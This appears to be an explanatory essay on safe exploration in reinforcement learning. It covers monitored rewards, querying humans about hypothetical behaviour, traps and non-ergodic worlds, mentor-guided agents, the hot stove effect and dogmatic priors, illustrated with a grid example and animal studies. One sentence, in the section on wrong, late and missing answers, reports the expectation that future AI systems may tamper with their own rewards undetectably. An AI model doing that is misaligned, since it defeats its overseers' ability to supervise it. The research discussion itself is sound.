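At first, the learner can't distinguish a permanently hidden reward from one that is merely hard to observe. An optimistic learner would keep returning to a hidden reward forever, while a pessimistic one would stop looking for rewards it could have seen. Monitored MBIE-EB, the 2025 algorithm by Kazemipour and colleagues that did better than Parisi and colleagues' method, handles this by dividing the learner's time between two kinds of episode.

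In an "optimise" episode, the learner tries to earn reward and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In an "observe" episode, it ignores what it might earn and tries to see rewards that it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, it uses the following upper estimate of the chance that another attempt will succeed:

1 − exp( −β / n )

With β = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the learner gradually gives less weight to a reward that never appears. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With base 2, for example, that is about 10 of the first 1,000 episodes and 13 of the first 10,000.

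Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm comes within ε of the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number is at most proportional to

S · A · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor works only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as for one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on 1/ρ.

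The algorithm led on 43 of 48 benchmarks, but in small worlds and with settings that the researchers tuned by hand for each one. In the test with hidden losses of 10 points, the learner could also collect gold bars worth 0.1 or a treasure chest worth 1, or run into a snake worth −10. To see any of these rewards, it had to switch on a monitor, and it lost 0.2 points for each step the monitor was on. The algorithm found the best worst-case policy both when the monitor always worked and when it worked 5% of the time. In the 5% case, it needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew from the start how the monitor behaved.

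However, this learner still has to enter a state to see its reward. It ignores the task's rewards during observe episodes, so a possible large penalty doesn't deter it. In our grid, it would walk through the unknown cell in an early observe episode and suffer the full harm if the cell was bad. The algorithm makes the learner avoid rewards it has tried and failed to see, but it doesn't make the first visit safe.

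### Generalising from visible rewards

Monitored MBIE-EB keeps a separate count for every state and action, so it can't transfer what it learns about one state to another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used a neural network to predict hidden rewards from visible ones. Their simulated robot earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for watering a wet plant. In one test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room, which makes the problem formally unsolvable. It still learned to water plants about equally well in both halves.

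The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering them subtracted a hidden point. The robot's observations distinguished cacti from other plants, but it watered them about as often. The network had generalized watering to plant-like objects, much as a Gaussian process with too long a length scale predicts safety too far beyond the states known to be safe.

A more cautious version of the robot used 500 networks trained on the same visible rewards, and planned for the average of the worst predictions in a random sample. One new kind of plant had features opposite to those of a cactus, and the ordinary robot watered it about four times per episode. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants slightly more often than the ordinary robot did. This suggests that disagreement between networks can make a learner cautious about unfamiliar things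 without making it cautious about everything. The test didn't measure how much reward the robot might have missed by leaving the new plants dry.

### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

A person may be able to recognise a dangerous floor from a picture before the robot reaches it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST that uses this ability. The learner first builds a model of how the world responds to its actions. It uses the model to generate imagined behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the learner uses them to plan in the real world.

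Ideally, the learner would ask whichever question would most improve its later performance. To calculate this, it would have to work out how each answer would change its policy and what would happen under the new policy. Reddy and colleagues instead generate four kinds of query that are easier to compute:

- **Maximum uncertainty.** The learner imagines behaviour on which the networks disagree most. In a car racing game, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down.
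- **Maximum predicted reward.** These queries expose behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good. In a navigation task, the networks at first predicted high rewards in a corner far beyond the goal, until the user labelled it neutral.
- **Minimum predicted reward.** These queries add examples of harm that the learner would rarely encounter otherwise. The imagined car drove off the road as quickly as possible.
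- **Maximum novelty.** The learner imagines behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled. Most of the earlier examples showed a moving car, so here it stood still.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users that always gave the correct label. In the navigation task, the learner trained in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its learner never entered the trap. Methods that requested labels only for states the learner had reached identified no unsafe states, and their learners failed 75% of the time. Although the ReQueST learner avoided the trap, it succeeded in only about 60% to 80% of tests, according to a chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*.

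The task strongly favoured ReQueST, because its queries could place the learner anywhere on the map, while the other methods rarely got near the trap. When the learner started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. In the racing game, ReQueST did better than the other methods even though the starting conditions in training and testing also matched. Removing the minimum-reward queries hurt its performance there the most.

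ReQueST also needs a model of the world, and Reddy and colleagues built theirs partly from random exploration, which can enter unsafe states. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks and that safe human demonstrations could replace the random exploration. The learner in our grid already has a correct map, so it could simulate the short route and ask about the unknown cell without taking a step.

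### ReQueST with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The learner saw a three-dimensional world through a simulated camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring this world so the learner could build its model. One person then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

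The learner had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard model-free learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors as they explored. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, the learner was about as safe as before. It didn't need examples of falling because people had given low scores to positions near the edge.

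The ReQueST learner collected two apples on average, while the model-free learner collected all three. When Rahtz and colleagues used simple labels instead of curves, the learner barely managed one apple. The 170 hours of work are easy to justify if a fall destroys an expensive machine, but they are far too many for a cell whose answer is worth 8 points.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A person would quickly lose patience with a learner that asked about everything unfamiliar. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a robot that must turn off a switch in a space with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot may change only what its user has explicitly permitted, but it can ask whether other changes are acceptable. It chooses its query to minimise the maximum regret that could remain after the answer. In their *On Querying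 for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the method was much faster than a more exhaustive search and found better queries than the best known heuristic.

When the robot knows of no safe plan, it needs to find one or establish that none exists. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, try to do this with as few questions as possible on average. The order of the questions affects that average. Suppose the only route crosses two unknown cells, which have a 10% and a 50% chance of being bad. If the robot asks about the riskier cell first, half the time the answer rules out the route and the robot needs no second question. It then asks 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.9 in the opposite order.

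### Wrong, late and missing answers

The formula for the value of an answer assumes that the answer is always right. For ten trips at p = 0.5, an answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 4.2 points instead of 8. Below about 79%, the answer is worth nothing, because the learner would check the cell either way.

Errors matter most in the case where asking seemed most valuable. Suppose again that a bad cell gives −1,000,000 and p is 0.01. If a person who is right 99% of the time says that the cell is good, the probability that it is bad falls to about 0.01%. For ten trips, the learner should enter only if this probability is below 0.006%, so it still takes the detour, as it would have without asking. The person would have to be right about 99.4% of the time for a single answer to change the route. Asking again helps only if the second answer doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, and two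 people looking at the same misleading picture may well both get it wrong.

A delay also lowers the value of an answer. If the learner takes the detour while it waits, it gives up 6 points per trip when the cell is good, or 3 on average at even odds. A free answer is worth 5 points if it arrives after one trip and 2 if it arrives after two. If the answer would take three or more trips, the learner does better to check the cell immediately. Krueger and colleagues assume that answers arrive immediately, and they note that people can't answer that quickly for a machine that acts much faster than they do.

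If requests only sometimes get a reply, the learner also loses points on the failed attempts. If each attempt uses 0.2 points and has a 5% chance of a reply, the learner spends an average of 4 points to get an answer. That is still less than the 8 points the answer is worth at even odds. If no reply ever comes, the learner has to use one of the other rules.

Some harms happen without any warning that a person could recognise. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and could drop it without any visible near-miss first. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could meaningfully judge a learner's long-term decisions about public transport or a course of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues also expect that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't detect, and say that guarding against this will require better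 methods of helping people supervise the systems.

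## Whether a bad visit can be undone

In the original grid, a bad cell subtracts 20 points and the learner continues. Now suppose that a bad cell ends the run and leaves the learner with a total of −20, as when a robot falls down a shaft on its first trip. Such a state is a trap, because no later action can recover the loss.

Avoiding the cell still earns 2N over N trips. Checking it on the first trip earns 8N if it is good and −20 if it is bad, so checking has the higher average when

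(1 − p) · 8N − 20p > 2N

which gives

p < 6N / (8N + 20)

| Number of trips | Threshold if the learner can carry on | Threshold if a bad cell ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Limit for very many trips | 1 | 0.75 |

A bad visit used to lose 16 points however many trips remained. It now loses 2N + 20, because the learner also gives up the 2 points it would have earned on every trip. More trips therefore raise both the possible loss and the possible gain. Over very many trips the 20 points hardly matter, and the learner is choosing between 2 points per trip for certain and 8 points per trip with probability 1 − p. The gamble is better only if 8(1 − p) exceeds 2, so p must be below 0.75.

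This ceiling is lower when the safe alternative is better. If the detour were worth 7 points instead of 2, the learner should never check a cell with more than a 12.5% chance of being bad. Smaller permanent losses also create a ceiling. If a bad cell took 20 points and damaged a wheel, so that every later detour earned 1 point instead of 2, the ceiling would be 86%.

A learner that maximizes its expected reward will still take large risks. With a hundred trips and a 0.7 probability (p) that checking destroys the learner, checking earns 226 points on average and avoiding earns 200, so the learner checks.

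An optimist still enters on the first trip, but its regret is no longer limited to 16 points. If the cell is bad, it loses 40 points over ten trips and 220 over a hundred. A learner that minimises its maximum regret now checks only if it will make at least six trips, instead of three. The CVaR threshold is α times the new Bayesian one, and a maximin learner still avoids the cell. For ten trips at p = 0.5, an answer from another source is now worth 20 points instead of 8.

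### Ergodicity

Most proofs about exploration exclude traps by assuming that the world is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel define this to mean that the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. The original grid is ergodic because the learner starts again at A after each trip, whatever happened in the cell, but the version with a trap is not.

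"Ergodic" has another meaning in the same field. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls a reward process non-ergodic if its average across many runs can differ from its average over time in a single run.

Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption even though it rarely holds in practice. For example, a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift can't get back up.

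### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a constraint. The learner may explore however it likes, provided that it could probably still get home if someone recalled it at a random time T. If S_T is its position at that time, an exploration policy is δ-safe when there is a return policy for which

average of Pr( the return policy gets from S_T to the home state ) ≥ δ

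The average covers every state the learner may be in at time T and every world it considers possible. The designer chooses δ rather than requiring certainty, which would rule out nearly all exploration.

A list of forbidden states isn't enough to define safety, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but fatal if the learner repeats it forever. It also isn't enough for every possible world to have a way back. If the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, a learner that doesn't know which world it is in may choose wrongly and get stuck.

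Using average transition probabilities can make a trap look harmless. Suppose a learner is in a room whose door either always opens or never opens, and the two cases are equally likely. If the learner averages them, it treats the door as having a 50% chance of opening on each try, so it calculates that it is sure to get out eventually. In fact, it has a 50% chance of being locked in forever.

Because this formulation is NP-hard, Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their program first finds a good policy for returning and a lower bound on its chance of success from each state, subtracting a penalty for moves with uncertain results. It then plans the exploration so that this bound averages at least δ. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, but some safe policies don't meet it and are rejected.

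The experiments used grids where each cell had a height from 1 to 5. The learner could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring cells when it entered a new cell. In one grid, a step east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back. The learner took that step only when δ, the required probability of being able to return, was 0.6 or lower, because the method overestimated the risk by a factor of two. In randomly generated grids, learners with the constraint explored more of the map than learners without it, which tended to get stuck at the bottom of a cliff.

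A simulated Mars rover showed the same effect. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps to explore an area of 2 km by 1 km. The middle column of the table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Safety level δ | Fall in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
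| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. This result comes from one simulated site, but the reason should apply more widely, since a stuck learner can't explore any further. Among the constrained rovers, those allowed more risk learned more.

The constraint doesn't rule out places that the learner can leave but should not have entered. In the original grid, a learner can always get home from a bad cell, so entering it counts as safe even if the cell takes away a million points. A robot that injures someone and then drives back to its charger also counts as safe, unless the designer includes the person's condition in the home state. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework also allows other constraints, such as a minimum expected total reward. In either version of the grid, a minimum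 of 2N would allow a check only where it is already at least as good as the detour under the Bayesian rule.

### Why some agents have to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), the environment is computable, meaning that a computer program could generate its responses, but the learner can't rule out any such program. The environment may have infinitely many states, it may change over time, and it never resets.

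Let V* be the highest discounted future reward that any policy could expect from the learner's present situation, and V the reward that its own policy can expect. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the difference

V* − V

approaches zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time approaches zero.

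As with R-max's guarantee, a learner in a trap can meet both definitions by doing as well as possible there. A guarantee of low regret is stricter, because regret includes the reward the learner lost by entering the trap.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent never reaches a point where it can expect nearly maximal reward from then on. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or eventually loses the ability to cause it, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself even if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't reach any fatal situation must have lost most of its abilities. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents.

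The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything again and again:

1. Suppose that in some recurring situation, the agent tries a certain plan only five times and never again.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it sees the same thing in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
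4. In the imagined environment, V* is therefore 1 every time the situation recurs, while V stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish. The agent is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must repeat every plan infinitely often, including any that might destroy it. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is below 1% after 500 attempts. The agent can avoid being destroyed only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears.

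The result is weaker when the learner has a correct map and the cell's type is fixed, because the learner can then rule out most of the imagined environments. One visit reveals the cell's type, so the learner has no reason to keep testing it. But if the learner must eventually act optimally whichever type the cell is, it has to make that one visit, which destroys the learner if the cell is a trap.

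### A Bayes-optimal learner can stop exploring

One response is to give up the guarantee and use a Bayes-optimal learner. Such a learner isn't asymptotically optimal in general, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given their theorem.

In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again then has a value of at most 0.46, so the learner stops trying it.

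How much a Bayes-optimal learner explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that the prior can lead such a learner to enter traps or to avoid them. In the grid with a trap and a hundred trips, a learner enters the cell if its prior is 0.70 but never does if its prior is 0.75. A supervisor could still help a Bayes-optimal learner by leading it to situations where it can learn without much danger.

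A learner with a good model can also explore without a supervisor if it knows which unknowns are harmless in the long run. Someone trying a new dish at a restaurant may not like it, but can be confident that it isn't poisonous. Similarly, the side cell in our earlier example can waste 4 points but do no other harm. The original unknown cell is also harmless in the long run, provided the learner knows that it can lose at most 20 points there and can carry on afterwards. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of exploration, because a learner that explores only where it expects no lasting harm doesn't aim to be optimal in every environment.

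### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it explores. The mentor might be a person or an existing program that the designer trusts. The rest of the time, Mentee maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

Mentee is more likely to hand over control to the mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. To estimate this, it calculates how much its beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy would be likely to change if the mentor took control for periods of various lengths. Because Mentee's prior contains finite uncertainty, the amount it can learn is limited, and the probability of handing over approaches zero.

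Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and may do better. They don't prove that Mentee is safe overall. It could generalise badly and enter a fatal state while trying to earn reward.

Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested in a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave 1 point 75% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, including one that used posterior sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

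The comparison favoured Mentee, because only its mentor knew where the traps were. Cohen and colleagues also didn't test a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the advantage came from the mentor and how much from exploring less.

Ebtekar and Cohen's more recent agent has a safety guarantee. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, like a learner whose detour already earns 7 of a possible 8 points. A mentor takes over if the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, with probability 1 / ∛t at step t.

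Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret compared with its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never causes an event that has a short, checkable description unless a mentor has caused it before. This rules out simple kinds of disaster if the mentors avoid them, but the agent may also miss good states that no mentor has entered.

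Each random handover to the mentors lasts ln t / (6 · (1 − γ)) steps, so with γ = 0.99 the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step.

### Guarantees for learners that ask for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), a learner faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. The payoff in each situation is the probability of avoiding catastrophe there. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series.

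A small average risk isn't enough for this objective. A learner with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of survival to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero.

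In general, no algorithm can both ask a mentor for help only rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor always avoids it. If the right action can change independently in many small regions, a learner that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up until catastrophe is nearly certain.

Their positive result rests on two main assumptions. The learner must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. Advice must also carry over between similar situations. If the mentor recommends an action in situation x′, using that action in x may change the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

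L · (distance between x and x′)

compared with the mentor's own choice in x. The learner never needs to see the payoffs.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choices. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks again. Learning limits the number of wrong predictions, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one can do.

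*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with traps, where the learner also has to earn reward. The learner and the mentor each start from the same state, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. A learner that falls into a trap early therefore keeps adding to its regret, whereas under asymptotic optimality it would count as a success. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, both the regret and the number of questions are at most proportional to

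T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10. The share of steps with a question does approach zero, but so slowly in complicated worlds that the learner would need help about half the time.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it has to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from the familiar ones, which no current method can do. Its regret measure also compares the learner only with the mentor. If the mentor doesn't know what the unknown cell contains and always takes the detour, a learner that does the same has no regret, even if the cell is good.

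*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies how to learn without a mentor when mistakes can cause irreparable damage. It proposes a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the distribution of situations stays fixed.

### Finding out whether a harm is permanent

Plaut and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without an additional assumption. They divide the assumptions researchers have used into three groups: every error is recoverable, the learner knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or someone can help it.

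A designer can often check which assumption is reasonable for a domain. A simulator can restart after any mistake, so a learner in one can explore as freely as R-max does. For a real machine, the designer needs to know whether anyone can repair it and how much that would cost. Suppose a technician can free our robot from the bad cell for 100 points, after which it finishes its trip. A bad visit then loses 116 points however many trips remain, and the threshold becomes 6N / (6N + 116), which again approaches 1 as N grows. But the repair is worthwhile only if the robot had more than 48 trips to make, because with fewer, abandoning it loses less.

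A harm can also be permanent for one machine but not for a group. If ten robots each have ten trips to make through identical corridors, one can go first and report to the others. A bad cell destroys that robot and loses 40 points, while a good one gains 60 points for each of the ten. Sending the first robot is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the cell is bad is below 0.94, compared with 0.60 for a robot on its own.

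Past records may help show whether a change is reversible. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues cites a method based on the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the records, there may be no way back from the second to the first. The evidence is weak if the records are short or nobody has tried to return.

If a visit could harm a person, a repair budget or a spare robot can't undo that. The designer then needs someone who already knows what is in the cell, or a rule that keeps the robot out until someone knows.

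## Whether a wrong prior gets corrected

A learner that enters a bad cell because its prior was too high discovers the error immediately, but one that avoids a good cell because its prior was too low gets no evidence about the cell and may never discover the error.

Over a hundred trips in the original grid, a check is worthwhile if p is below 0.974. Suppose the learner starts with p = 0.98 and the cell is good. It takes the detour on every trip, earns 200 points instead of 800, and still has p = 0.98 at the end. The opposite mistake, entering a bad cell because p was too low, loses only 16 points.

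A less extreme prior can have the same effect if the learner discounts later trips or believes that a bad cell would end the run, because both lower the threshold. A false belief that the harm is permanent is therefore especially likely to go uncorrected.

### The hot stove effect

A learner can also form a pessimistic belief through bad luck. Suppose each pass through the unknown cell has a 90% chance of giving +2 and a 10% chance of giving −20. The cell's average reward is −0.2, so the short route is worth 5.8 points on average, compared with 2 for the detour. A simple learner tries the short route and keeps using it while the cell's average reward so far is above −4.

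The learner has a 27% chance of receiving −20 on at least one of its first three passes. If it does, its average falls below −4 and it never returns. A learner with a lucky start overestimates the cell, but it keeps entering, and further passes bring its average closer to the true value.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which researchers usually attribute to character or culture. Denrell and March suggest that learning itself can produce this pattern, because it favours repeating whatever has worked. Among many copies of our simple learner, more than a quarter would abandon the better route, even though none of them is averse to risk.

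This can also happen when the learner samples an option less because it thinks the option is worse, without avoiding it completely. Denrell extends the theory to such learners in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

### Experiments with people

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested how people learn when they get feedback only on what they try. In the first experiment, 88 students played a computer game called BeanFest, in which they had to keep up their energy by eating beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean added or subtracted 10 units of energy, and students saw its effect only if they ate it. Each turn used up 1 unit whether or not they ate. Each of 36 beans appeared three times, and students received 5 cents for every unit they had left at the end.

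If we ignore the limits of the energy meter and any resemblance between beans, a bean that will appear three times is worth eating the first time unless it is more than 75% likely to be bad. The students ate just over 60% of the beans in the first round. In later rounds they ate fewer bad beans, but they didn't eat significantly more of the good ones.

The students then classified beans as good or bad without feedback. They were right about 77% of the bad beans they had seen in the game but only 61% of the good ones. A student who calls every unfamiliar bean bad will also do better on the bad ones, so this difference alone doesn't prove that avoidance preserved false beliefs. Fazio and colleagues then tried several ways of changing how readily people ate the beans. The difference disappeared only when people got feedback on beans they hadn't eaten, which suggests that missing evidence was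 the main cause.

The students also judged beans that had not appeared in the game. They gave more weight to resemblance to a known bad bean than to resemblance to a known good one. One false belief can therefore keep a learner away from similar things it has never tried.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, study a related problem that arises when people pay attention to too few features. Suppose packages are blue or red and square or round. Opening a package loses 1 point if it is blue and square, and gains 1 point otherwise. A person who opens a few blue squares may decide that all blue packages are bad and leave the round blue ones shut too. If the four kinds are equally common, this person averages 0.5 points per package instead of 0.75. They now open only red packages, which are all good, so nothing they see contradicts their rule.

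In a task of this kind, people who saw results only for the packages they opened tended to use only one feature, while people who saw every result used both. Rich and Gureckis report that people reliably fell into this "learning trap" even with interventions that should have helped.

Children may be less susceptible. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better. Exploring more can also lose more reward.

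### Mice and an unfamiliar object

Akiti and colleagues let mice get used to an open arena, then put a harmless, unfamiliar object near one corner. They counted a visit whenever a mouse came within 7 cm of the object. They called a visit cautious if the mouse kept its nose closer to the object than its tail throughout, and confident if its tail was closer at some point. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen, Dayan and Langdon, 2025) uses a planning model to explain the behavior of 26 of these mice.

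All the mice began with cautious visits. Twelve "brave" mice switched to confident visits and later spent less time at the object. Five "intermediate" mice also switched, but the time they spent there didn't decline. Nine "timid" mice never made a confident visit.

In the model, each mouse believes that a predator may be nearby. It can stay at the object for two, three or four turns, and thinks that the danger grows with each turn. If θ₃ is the probability that a predator notices the mouse on turn 3, having missed it until then, and the other θs have similar meanings, the probability that the predator has noticed it by turn τ is

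h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂) · (1 − θ₃) · … · (1 − θ_τ)

The mouse doesn't know the θs, so it starts with a prior for each and updates it after every turn without a predator. How far its estimate moves depends on how inflexible the prior is. Suppose two mice start with estimates of 0.25 for θ₂ and 0.5 for θ₃. The first mouse's prior for θ₂ counts as much as 4 earlier visits, and the second's counts as much as 100. After ten two-turn visits without a predator, the first mouse lowers its estimate of θ₂ to 0.07, and the second lowers it only to 0.23.

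Neither mouse has learned anything about the third turn. The estimated danger of a three-turn visit falls from 0.63 to 0.54 for the first mouse and to 0.61 for the second. The estimate can't fall below 0.5 until they stay for a third turn, however many two-turn visits they make. A mouse that keeps coming back can therefore stay pessimistic if its visits are short.

The model also gives each mouse a drive to explore. Visits use up this drive, and confident visits use it up faster than cautious ones. The drive recovers while the mouse stays away. The mouse approaches when the drive outweighs the danger it expects. A timid mouse's drive runs low before its belief about the danger has changed much, so the mouse visits less often and its visits stay short and cautious. Shen and colleagues call this self-censoring.

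Each mouse in the model maximises CVaR at every step, with its own value of α. In the fits, timid mice had a lower, more risk-averse α, less flexible priors and higher estimates of the danger of long visits than brave mice. The two groups' average estimates for the second turn were similar, at 0.28 for timid mice and 0.22 for brave ones.

Unlike the learner in the grid, a timid mouse keeps gathering some evidence. Its drive recovers, it returns to the object, and no predator ever appears. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually make confident visits, though this could take a very long time. The experiment didn't last long enough to test this.

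### Risk aversion or a gloomy prior

Shen and colleagues couldn't tell whether timid mice were more averse to risk or expected more danger. Either would make a mouse give more weight to the chance of being caught by a predator, so a lower α with a more optimistic prior fitted the data about as well as a higher α with a more pessimistic one. The grid has the same ambiguity, since setting α to 0.5 there has the same effect as doubling p.

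The model fitted the mice equally well when every mouse was risk-neutral and only the priors differed, so different priors are enough to explain the behaviour. It couldn't fit them when every mouse had the same prior and only risk aversion (α) differed, partly because some mice would stay for three turns but not four. But the priors have six adjustable numbers and α is only one, so the better fit isn't strong evidence that the mice had the same attitude to risk.

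More information can correct an overly pessimistic prior, but it doesn't remove risk aversion, so the two explanations predict different behavior once a learner knows the true rewards. Suppose the learner has found out that the cell in the grid gives −20 on one pass in ten and +2 otherwise. A risk-neutral learner takes the short route, even if its prior was too pessimistic. A learner that considers only the worst tenth of single trips still takes the detour.

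Nine other mice met a familiar object in a new setting. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse, and as a group they became confident sooner than the brave mice that met an unfamiliar object. Their fitted priors were less pessimistic, which suggests that earlier exposure had reassured them. Their fitted α was also higher, which would be surprising if risk aversion were a stable trait. But the fits can't separate the effects of the prior from those of α, so the whole difference may lie in the mice's beliefs.

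The study has other limits. There was no real predator, so the mice's fear of one is inferred from how they moved. Shen and colleagues modelled the drive to explore with a convenient formula because a full Bayesian calculation would have been too complicated. They also reduced each mouse's movements to two kinds of visit and averaged them over a few long phases. In their model, visits can only get longer, but a few mice made shorter visits later on. Akiti and colleagues had explained their data without supposing that the mice plan. They assumed that the mice began with different levels of learned threat. Self-confirming avoidance is a plausible explanation for the timid mice, but these data don't rule out simpler ones.

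### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a gloomy prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy, however poor. Their main subject is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly under a prior that includes every computable environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out.
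2. Imagine a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
3. Give this world a probability of 1 / (1 + ε), and divide the remaining ε / (1 + ε) among all computable environments according to an ordinary prior.
4. While the agent follows the policy, the imagined world and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations. Bayes' theorem therefore leaves the probability of hell unchanged.
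5. The agent expects to earn at most ε / (1 + ε) by departing from the policy. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects to earn more than ε.

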